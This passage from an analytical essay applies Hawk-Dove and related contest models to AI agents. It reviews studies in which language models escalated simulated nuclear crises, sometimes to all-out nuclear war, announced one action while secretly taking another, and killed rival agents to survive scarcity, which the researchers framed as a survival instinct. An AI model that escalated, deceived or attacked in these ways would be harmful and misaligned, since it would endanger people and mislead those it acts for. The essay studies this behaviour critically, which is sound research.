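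In the first arrangement, copies could also inspect each other and report back only what was needed for a settlement. An agent could then prove its strength without revealing a weakness that its opponent might exploit. This would serve the same purpose as a display, without the effort or the risk of injury.

In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a 2026 essay for the same group, DiGiovanni studies agents that commit to programs before they bargain. A program takes information about the opponent's program as input, so it can make a conditional commitment. For example, an agent might demand the whole prize if it can prove that its opponent would eventually give in, and otherwise insist on at least half and fight if the two disagree. Two agents with this program can split a prize of 40 equally. The same agent would take the whole prize from an opponent that always yields and fight one that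 insists on 30.

Agents can make such commitments in stages. DiGiovanni suggests that they could hand later decisions to a successor, or that tools for examining a model's inner workings could make its commitments verifiable. An agent could also refuse to learn about its opponent's commitments. If Bob knows that Alice can't see his high demand, he gains less by committing to it early. But Bob might refuse to look at Alice's commitments for the same reason, and both could end up with incompatible demands.

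Retaliators are vulnerable because Doves can increase among them by drift. Conditional programs can solve this problem when all agents can read each other's code, because they can recognize an opponent that would never fight back. Suppose a program displays only to exact copies of itself and plays Hawk against everyone else. With V = 40 and C = 100, two copies average 20 each. Against this program, a Hawk averages −30 and a Dove gets 0, so neither can invade. The program can also spread when rare, because it averages 12 against ordinary Hawk-Dove players, just as they do against each other, but 20 when it meets a copy.

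This example, inferred from the earlier models, is a secret handshake that nobody can fake. Its weakness is that agents fight any opponent whose code differs at all from their own. If two companies release different versions, agents from one company fight those from the other every time and average −30. More tolerant programs would avoid this, but they would have to determine which differences were harmless.

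Inspectable commitments can therefore lead to peace or, as with visible Hawks, to more fighting. Clifton likewise argues that more credible commitments could encourage AI agents to make threats more often, and that total losses from conflict could rise. Even if commitments are perfectly credible, two agents can commit to incompatible demands before either knows what the other has done.

Clifton discusses several remedies. Agents could agree in advance to bargain again if their first commitments clash. Developers could also give an agent a surrogate goal, so that it responds to a threat of something harmless as it would to a threat against what its overseer values. An opponent that carried out the harmless threat would do little damage. These remedies require agents that can make and verify commitments, and Clifton warns that AI might become able to start destructive conflicts before it has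 those abilities.

DiGiovanni's model assumes that all commitments are fully credible and that only two agents interact at a time, and it leaves out reputation. Unlike the ESS models, it doesn't assume that agents reach an equilibrium. That seems sensible for agents that may make new commitments before a population has had time to adjust.

### Prior possession and other roles

AI agents can often verify which of them claimed a resource first, because computers keep time-stamped records. A rule such as "first come, first served" could therefore settle contests as ownership does in Bourgeois, with fewer mistakes about who the owner is. This suggests that agents would escalate less, but Bourgeois is stable only if C exceeds V, so backups that reduce C far enough would let Hawks invade. Agents that can choose their opponents might also seek out owners that give way, as the learners did in Foley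 and colleagues' simulations, which led to anti-Bourgeois.

*Serious Games* (2026) proposes the war of attrition as a model for resource contests between people and AI. An AI agent's persistence would depend on how much it values the resource, and repeated contests might lead to conventions. However, one side may lose far more by waiting than the other. Suppose a person and an AI agent both value a prize at 40, but the person loses 10 for each hour of waiting and the agent loses 0.1. Under Parker and Rubenstein's rule, the person should leave at once. This would avoid a long dispute, but the agent would win every time. Grafen's argument about conventions that always exclude the same individuals suggests that people would eventually have little reason to respect this one if they had no other way to get what they needed.

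## Experiments on escalation and selection with AI agents

Researchers have begun to collect evidence on what contest models predict about AI agents. Most experiments use large language models, AI systems trained on huge amounts of text. The researchers usually put these systems in a dispute and record their behavior. In a few studies, agents that get better results become more common, which shows what selection favors.

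### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Developers have since released stronger models. Each pair of different models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

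On every turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then announced an intended action and secretly chose a real one, which could differ. They had 30 options, ranging from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional war to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program simulated an accident by replacing a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and told only that model.

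Eight of the options were concessions, and no model chose one. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of all choices. Threats rarely worked. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level moves, and after 18% of those that reached tactical nuclear use or higher. They counter-escalated more often than they complied.

Payne suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to capitulate, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. Another possible explanation is that every game had a winner, even when it reached full nuclear war, whereas in Chicken both sides do worst when neither yields. A player that cares only about winning gets nothing by conceding, so it should escalate for even a small chance of victory, like an animal with no future outside the contest. Payne did not tell the models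 exactly what to maximize, but if they were trying to win, their refusal to concede doesn't show that they were committed types.

Win rates depended heavily on whether the scenario had a deadline. Leaving out games between copies, the results were:

| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
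| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually signaled restraint and followed through. Opponents learned that they could escalate safely, much as a Hawk would against a Dove it could recognize. With a deadline, GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive. In one game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12, and its reasoning raised the possibility that its opponent's resolve was cracking. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

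This reversal fits the idea that contestants with little future take greater risks, since a player that is losing on the last turn has nothing left to protect. But only four of GPT-5.2's games against other models had no deadline, and Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Some instructions also encouraged boldness, with one leader's profile calling for risk-taking and some scenarios warning that the opportunity might not come again.

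GPT-5.2 started an all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident raised its move from a lower level of nuclear escalation to the maximum. The risk of such an accident resembles the risk that contestants accept in brinkmanship. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately once.

Identical agents did not always hold back when they played each other. Two copies of Claude reached nuclear use on turn 4, and one had won by turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signaling. Kin selection predicts restraint between copies only if selection has acted on their combined success, and nothing suggests that it had here.

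### Stories with the structure of Chicken

Payne's game had no fixed payoffs for each outcome. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler test with 1,535 short scenarios about risks from AI, such as military escalation and election manipulation. Each scenario is structured as a two-player game, and 379 are games of Chicken. The researchers tested 15 models and paired each model's decision for one side with its decision for the other.

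Both sides cooperated in 77% of the Chicken scenarios, but in only 47% of the Prisoner's Dilemmas. The difference was very large for some models:

| Model | Best combined outcome in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Best combined outcome in Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 87% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 54% |
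| Qwen3 8B | 27% | 36% |

In some Chicken scenarios, the combined payoff is just as high when only one side yields. The measure also counts those outcomes as successes, so the rate at which both sides yielded may be somewhat below 77%. Even so, the contrast suggests that many models respond to the danger of mutual escalation, as Hawk-Dove predicts. Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 usually defected when defecting was the better reply whatever the other side did, but seldom did so when a clash would be disastrous for both.

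Selection would not necessarily preserve a high rate of yielding. If both sides yield in 77% of contests and choose independently, each yields about 88% of the time. With illustrative values of V = 40 and C = 100, a Hawk would average about 31 against such opponents and a Dove about 18, so an aggressive agent could do much better than the restrained agents around it.

Cobben and colleagues also tried to improve outcomes for six of the models, but in Chicken, adding a binding contract or an exchange of non-binding messages made outcomes worse. Mutual crashes rose from 6% of cases to 38% with contracts and 26% with messages. When models learned that the other side would swerve, they often drove straight ahead. Hawk is the best reply to Dove, so a promise to yield gives the other side a reason to escalate, and if both sides reason this way they collide.

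A mediator that privately recommended an action to each side worked better. Across all the games, it raised the share of outcomes with the highest combined payoff by 31 percentage points. In a contest, such a mediator can serve the same purpose as an ownership convention by recommending that one side insist and the other yield.

The models' restraint also depended on how the game was described. When the researchers added numerical payoffs to the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken stories, the share of best combined outcomes fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points. The effect varied between models, some of which hardly changed.

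### Attacks when food runs out

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, gave agents an attack that always killed its target, whereas an agent that escalates in Chicken risks a crash. Their simulation resembles Sugarscape, a model of simple creatures gathering food on a grid. The agents use energy on every turn and die when it runs out. They can collect food, share energy, reproduce, or kill a neighbor and take its energy. The instructions described these rules but did not tell the agents to survive.

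To test extreme scarcity, the researchers put two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. Staying still uses one unit per turn, so each agent could last about 20 turns, or roughly twice as long if it immediately killed the other.

GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials. All eight models are now old.

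The attacks fit the theory of fatal fighting, because an agent that is about to starve has little future to lose and the instructions mentioned no risk to the attacker. But the theory predicts that every agent trying to survive should attack, and most models didn't. In a larger simulation with food, GPT-4o shared often and attacked only occasionally. This suggests scarcity increased its attacks, although the simulations also differed in other ways, including the number of agents.

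Masumori and Ikegami see the attacks as evidence of a survival instinct learned from human writing. The effect of adding one sentence to the instructions makes this less convincing. When the agent was also told that it was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83% to 17% and Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate stayed at 50%. Judging by the percentages, each condition probably had six trials, with GPT-4o attacking in five without the added sentence and one with it. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 8% of the time.

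### Users who copy successful agents

None of these experiments let behavior with higher payoffs spread. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulates 512 users who copy each other's choice of AI agent. The agents play social dilemmas, in which selfish behavior benefits the individual but leaves everyone worse off if everyone adopts it.

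The researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, small models that their developers have already surpassed. For every game, they had each model write 512 strategies with a selfish aim and 512 with a collective aim, first in words and then as code. The code could base its moves on how many players had cooperated in earlier rounds, but not on which ones.

In each generation, users played in groups of 4 or 64. Each user then compared results with another user chosen at random and sometimes copied that user's model and aim. If d is the other user's advantage, measured on a scale where all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the probability of copying is

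1/(1 + e^(−d)).

A user therefore copies an equally successful user half the time, and one with the largest possible advantage 73% of the time. Occasional random changes kept every option available. Willis and colleagues ran each simulation for 2,000 generations and repeated it 100 times. They scored the group's total payoff from 0% (the lowest possible) to 100% (the highest).

| Game | Users with a collective aim, groups of 4 | Total payoff, groups of 4 | Users with a collective aim, groups of 64 | Total payoff, groups of 64 |
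|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying for a public good | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Large groups did badly in all three games. Willis and colleagues think small groups did better because some of them consisted entirely of agents with a collective aim, and these groups earned enough to attract imitators. In the public goods game, players also have more incentive to contribute in small groups, because each contribution doubles in value and the whole group shares it equally. A player who gives 1 unit gets back 0.5 in a group of 4 but only 0.03 in a group of 64.

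The game of preventing a shared disaster is the closest to Chicken. If at least half the players contribute 1 unit each, everyone receives 2. With only two players, a player would end with 3 if only the other contributed, 2 if it contributed, and 1 if neither did. The best reply to a player who refuses is therefore to contribute, just as Dove is the best reply to a Hawk.

This may explain why groups of 4 did fairly well in that game even though 82% of users had a selfish aim. If nobody had contributed, the total payoff would have been 14% of the way from the lowest to the highest possible. These groups reached 57%, so many selfish agents must have contributed. In groups of 64, where one contribution rarely decides the outcome, the total payoff reached 23%, almost exactly what it would have been if everyone had refused to contribute. Selfish aims therefore do not always lead to the worst behavior,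 because giving way can be in an agent's own interest.

These simulations assume that users care only about payoffs and can switch models freely, so they show where imitation leads under those conditions, not what actual users will do. The results also depend on how strongly the simulated users favor successful agents, although larger groups carried a greater risk of poor outcomes at every strength the researchers tried.

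### When agents can retaliate

Selection can favor cooperation when agents meet in pairs and remember what the other did. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four models (GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.5 Flash) write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with 1,000 rounds per match. In each round, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

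Zúñiga Bolívar then put the strategies through a Moran process, a model of selection in a small population of fixed size. At each step, one agent reproduces and its copy replaces an agent picked at random. Agents with higher payoffs are more likely to reproduce. This continues until only one type is left. Each population had 12 agents, and the process ran 500 times for every combination of the four models and three ways of writing the instructions.

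When the types began in equal numbers, cooperative agents took over most often in 10 of the 12 combinations, and neutral agents did in the other two. Aggressive agents took over in 2% to 27% of runs, below the 33% expected by chance. Even when they began with 8 of the 12 places, they took over in every combination less often than their 67% starting share.

The cooperative strategies did well because they behaved like Retaliators. With the basic instructions, GPT-5.4 Mini's cooperative strategies cooperated with each other in every round but with aggressive opponents in only about 3% of rounds. Cooperative agents averaged 3 points per round against each other, while aggressive agents averaged about 1.1 against cooperative ones.

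Random drift matters here, as it does between Retaliator and Mouse. When Claude had the basic instructions, the cooperative and neutral strategies it wrote behaved almost identically, and each took over in 49% of runs. Mistakes also weakened retaliation. When 10% of moves changed at random, aggressive agents won more often in all 12 combinations, winning 14% to 40% of runs.

Asking each of the four models to criticize and rewrite its strategies raised the payoffs of aggressive agents relative to cooperative ones. For Claude, aggressive takeovers rose from 2% to 23%. Better strategic advice may make aggression more competitive, but these results come from a single set of strategies for each combination.

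Zúñiga Bolívar notes the contrast with Willis and colleagues but leaves open whether population size or the selection method explains it. Another likely reason is that an agent in a pair can punish its partner for defecting, whereas refusing to cooperate in a large anonymous group hurts everyone, including those who cooperated.

Retaliation also requires that players meet again. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Most included both language models and ten classic strategies, such as Tit for Tat, which copies the opponent's last move. Populations had up to 24 agents. After each of the first four phases, strategies with above-average scores gained places in the population and the others lost them. The models were much older than those in the 2026 studies, and the researchers ran each tournament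 only once.

They varied the chance that a match would end after each round. Against an opponent that cooperates until someone defects and then never cooperates again, defecting gains 2 points at once but loses 2 in every later round. It is therefore worthwhile only if the players can expect less than one further round. They can expect three further rounds when the chance of ending is 25%, and a third of a round when it is 75%.

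The results followed this logic. When each match had a 25% chance of ending after each round, the tournament that included GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash finished with the same population it started with. When the chance was 75%, Gemini cooperated 2% of the time and grew from 2 agents to 16, while GPT-4o mini cooperated 96% of the time and died out. The other eight survivors were copies of a version of Tit for Tat that begins by defecting.

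### Why these results do not settle the question for Hawk-Dove

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is the best choice whatever the other player does. In Hawk-Dove, the best reply to a Hawk is to yield if C is greater than V. Selection can therefore eliminate every cooperator when players meet only once, but it can't eliminate every Dove.

Evidence that selection favors selfish agents in a social dilemma does not show that it would favor agents that always escalate. Such evidence is more relevant if backups or unreported losses bring C, the loss from a lost fight, below V, the value of the contested resource, because Hawk-Dove is then a Prisoner's Dilemma.

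Training can also affect how a model plays Chicken. *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (Huh and Mohapatra, 2025) describes a method for training Google's Gemma 3 12B on several classic games, including Chicken. Part of the method rewards the model for naming the action game theory prescribes, given what the other player did. In Chicken, that means yielding to an opponent that will not yield and standing firm against one that will. A model that learned this would resemble the flexible agents that give way to visible Hawks.

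*Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to selection in Hawk-Dove because it tests programs that choose among language models by their results in Chicken and four other games. The researchers used ten open models from the Granite, Mistral, Llama and Qwen families, all much smaller than the leading models. First, every pair of models played each other 300 times, one round at a time.

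In Chicken, the two models that never dared, Granite 4.1 3B and Granite 4.1 30B, had the highest scores, 87.5 and 87.3 out of 100. Granite 4.1 8B dared in 96% of rounds and had the lowest score, 69.6. In Hawk-Dove terms, opponents dared more often than the stable rate, so an agent did better by yielding. The Granite results also show that a model's family is a poor predictor of how aggressive it is.

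The researchers then let a program choose a model for each of 300 rounds. The most successful program used Thompson sampling, a method that tries different options and gradually favors those that have done best. Its feedback combined the game score with how cheap each model was to run. Against opponents that each used one fixed model, it scored 87.4 in Chicken. The two models that never dared each scored about the same, 86.7, in similar matches. Mammadli and colleagues do not report which models the program chose, so its score alone doesn't show that it learned to avoid models that dared.

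More importantly, the opponents in Chicken did not change in response to these choices. In an evolving population, daring becomes more advantageous as daring agents become rarer, so a program that favored restraint at first might later have to favor escalation.
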